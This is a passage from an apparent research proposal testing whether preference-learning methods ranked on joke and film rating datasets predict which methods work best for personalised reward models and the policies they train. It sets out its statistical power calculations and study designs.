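Spearman's rank correlation between two rankings of n methods is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. With eight methods, ρ must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose two collections agree on everything except that the first and fifth methods change places. Then Σd² is 32 and ρ is 0.62, which is not significant. With 20 methods, the same swap leaves ρ at 0.98, and the threshold falls to about 0.45.

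If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of eight methods would find a significant result only about 29% of the time, compared with about 80% for a study of 20. *Before They Can Solve* used only ten models, so the 95% confidence interval around MBPP's correlation of 0.09 is wide, running from about −0.59 to 0.69. MBPP might therefore still be a fairly good proxy.

Even with twenty methods, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.83. Part one could therefore show that ratings have some predictive value, but it could distinguish that value from the control's only if the difference were large.

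The 20 methods also have to differ substantially. LoRe with five tastes and LoRe with six would rank next to each other on every collection, so including both would add almost no information. Including methods that are certain to fail, such as random guessing, would raise the correlation without helping anyone choose among serious candidates.

The results would support method transfer if the correlations between ratings and language-model comparisons were clearly above zero and close to the control. They would count against it if the language-model collections agreed with each other but not with Jester or MovieLens. If the language-model collections also disagreed among themselves, no single dataset would be a sound basis for choosing a method.

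The researchers should also report how much accuracy a laboratory would lose on PRISM by using Jester to choose its method. If the best method on Jester is 66% accurate on PRISM and the best method on PRISM is 67% accurate, the loss is one percentage point, however low the correlation.

Some methods may be better at learning from small datasets, so a high correlation would not show that results on jokes reflect anything specific to preferences. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which tests whether commonsense benchmarks predict related language tasks, faces a similar problem. It removes the part of each score that is predictable from a model's size, family and results on unrelated benchmarks, then correlates what is left. Part one could include a prediction task unrelated to preferences, so that each method's general learning ability could be removed in the same way.

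### Part two: why a method loses its advantage

Characteristics of a dataset help predict which methods will do well on it. When Grishina and colleagues added such characteristics to their model, the average Kendall correlation between predicted and actual rankings on new datasets rose from 0.489 to 0.572. They had 89 datasets, and the six in this study are too few to learn which characteristics matter. Part two instead changes one dataset, as they did when they shuffled the order of events. It makes Jester more like human feedback step by step and records which change removes a method's advantage over the pooled model.

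| Property | Jester as collected | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73,421 | 1,500, as in PRISM |
| Judgments per person | About 56 ratings | 18 comparisons |
| Judges per joke | About 41,000 | 1 |
| Strength of preference | −10 to +10 | Only which joke is better |
| Description of the joke | Its number | Its text |
| Errors | Those visitors made | 20% of training comparisons reversed |

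An error rate of 20% would by itself make people repeat their choices 68% of the time, the same rate that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found for model answers. The real visitors are already inconsistent, so the study should also try 5% and 10%. The test data must stay the same throughout, except for any change in the information the methods receive about each joke.

With only one judge per joke, Jester's 100 jokes would supply only 50 comparisons. For methods that identify jokes by number, researchers can avoid this limit by giving each visitor's copy of a joke a new number, so that no two visitors seem to have judged the same joke. This does not work for methods that read the text, because the copies have the same wording, so MovieLens suits those methods better. Its 27,278 films could supply up to 13,639 comparisons without using any film twice, enough for about 750 people with 18 comparisons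 each. These methods would read plot summaries without titles, to guard against memorised ratings.

Earlier experiments suggest that thinning the data will change how the methods rank. *Preference Networks* (2014) randomly removed training ratings while keeping the test set fixed. Collaborative filtering did best with plenty of ratings but badly with few, while predictions from item descriptions held up well with few. Combining the two methods improved on both. A laboratory that tested the two only on the full set of ratings would have picked collaborative filtering, which is the wrong choice for feedback as sparse as PRISM's.

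*A Comparative Study of Collaborative Filtering Algorithms* (Lee, Sun and Lebanon, 2012) tested 15 methods on Netflix film ratings while varying the number of users, the number of films and the share of user-film pairs with a rating. Two methods that did very well on dense data did worse than the simplest averages on sparse data. The effects of these factors also depended on one another. For example, one method's accuracy depended strongly on the numbers of users and films when 1% or 3% of pairs had ratings, but not when 5% did.

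Part two therefore has to test the changes in combination. Suppose a personalised method is 5 points more accurate than the pooled model on the full data. It keeps 4 points of that advantage when each person gives few judgments, because thousands of other people have rated the same jokes. It also keeps 4 when each joke has only one judge, because each person has judged many jokes. With both changes, it has neither source of information and may lose all 5 points, whereas adding up the losses from separate tests would give an expected loss of only 2.

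Making or omitting each of six changes gives 64 versions of the data. Testing 20 methods on ten random samples of each version requires 12,800 fits on small datasets. A standard half-size design with 32 versions can still measure the effect of every change and every pair of changes, provided that larger combinations have little additional effect.

The researchers should repeat the thinning on human feedback to check whether it has the same effect there. They could follow the procedure of Kaufmann and colleagues, who randomly kept one of the four judgments of each MultiPref pair to imitate ordinary feedback data. For smaller samples, Kaufmann and colleagues added whole annotators one at a time, because sampling single comparisons would have left many annotators with only one or two. The researchers could also run the experiment on Community Alignment's shared prompts, which have ten or more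 judges each.

If the methods rank much the same on thinned Jester as on PRISM, but not on full Jester, the shape of the data explains the failure to transfer, and a thinned joke collection could serve as an easy first test. If the rankings still differ after all six changes, the cause probably lies in what people judged or how they judged it. Part two cannot separate these explanations, because the thinned data are still ratings of jokes. A failure at the text step would also be ambiguous, because 100 jokes may be too few to learn from.

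Another possible remedy is to give more weight to the comparisons that predict the target best. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this with questions from standard language-model tests in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the unweighted tests had a rank correlation of 0.15 with a helpfulness ranking produced by a reward model instead of people. Weighting the questions raised it to 0.71. But finding good weights took about 1,000 models, so weights fitted to 20 preference models would mostly reflect chance.

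### Part three: whether one taste predicts another

In part three, the same people would rate jokes and films and compare model answers. Higashi found some consistency in students' tastes across art, fashion and landscapes, but the students judged only pictures. *MemoryCD* (2026) tested how well language models predict a person's preferences in one product category from their history in another. Records about electronics reduced GPT-5's average error on home and kitchen products from 0.43 to 0.30, but records about books made little difference. Tastes in jokes may be even less useful for predicting which explanations and advice a person prefers.

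*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) comes closer to the required design. It has 100 judgments from each of 21 people on which answers were more helpful, and the same number on which were less harmful. But only ten people did both tasks, and detecting a correlation of 0.2 between two personal characteristics 80% of the time takes about 190 people. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780.

A suitable study might recruit 800 people. Each would rate 50 jokes and 50 films they had seen, and compare 60 pairs of language model answers. Half of these pairs would be the same for everyone, so the researchers could check whether people who agree about jokes also agree about answers. The answers would have to differ in values and style. A week later, everyone would repeat ten judgments of each kind.

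The researchers would then predict each person's choices between answers in four ways:

- with a pooled model
- with a model that also receives the person's joke and film ratings
- with the same model given a random other participant's ratings
- with a model that receives 20 of the person's other choices between answers

If people's own joke and film ratings improved the predictions and a stranger's ratings did not, that would support predictor transfer. The model trained on directly relevant data shows how much improvement is possible. If that model improved the predictions but the joke and film ratings did not, that would count against transfer.

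The repeated judgments would show how much of any failure comes from people's inconsistency. The study would collect 8,000 repeats for answers alone, compared with 75 in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. It would also be the first to directly compare how consistently the same people judge jokes and answers.

Researchers could test one version of predictor transfer without new participants by training a text-reading model on Jester and testing it on PRISM without refitting. Accuracy near 50% would confirm that learning which jokes people find funny does not help a model pick good answers. Neither experiment could show whether the best method for jokes is also the best method for answers, because a method may learn both kinds of preference well even if they are unrelated.

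### Part four: whether better methods train better assistants

Part four needs 15 to 20 methods whose performance on ratings in part one ranged from poor to good. Each method would produce a reward model from the same Community Alignment comparisons, and each reward model would train a copy of the same policy on the same prompts. The reward models should start from the same language model as the policy, since Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch can cancel the benefit of higher accuracy. They should also stay frozen while the policies train, like the collaborative filters in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, so that only the reward differs between policies.

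An experiment of this size is feasible. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the differences between the policies, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. A benchmark's value as a proxy therefore has to be tested rather than assumed from its general subject.

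The methods must also differ enough in quality, because accuracy can look useless when every candidate is about equally accurate. In *R-Align* (2026), the reward models' accuracies on one benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, and their correlation with the quality of the trained policies was only 0.37. A score that also depended on the reasons the reward models gave for their choices had a correlation of 0.95. The researchers should still leave out methods that are certain to fail, as in part one.

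Before the compute-intensive training, the researchers could use each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses this method and reinforcement learning to check whether a benchmark for personalised reward models predicts the quality of the resulting answers. The researchers should also measure each reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers, because Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading.

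New people would judge the trained policies, so that no policy benefits from having learned the judges' habits. The study would need about 780 comparisons per policy, or about 13,300 for 17 policies, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% win rate against a baseline. Detecting a 52% win rate with the same probability would take about 4,900 comparisons per policy. Judges of personalised policies would first supply about 20 choices. They would then compare answers written for them with answers written for another judge, without knowing which was which. If they liked both equally, any advantage of the personalised policies over the pooled policy would come from generally better answers, not from personalisation.

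The study would support transfer to policies if the methods that predicted joke and film ratings more accurately also trained the policies that people preferred. If accuracy on language-model comparisons predicted which policies people preferred but accuracy on ratings did not, the problem would lie in the ratings. If neither did, the problem would lie in using accuracy to choose a reward model, whatever the data. The findings would apply to one starting policy and one training procedure, so a laboratory would have to repeat at least the best and worst cases on its own model.
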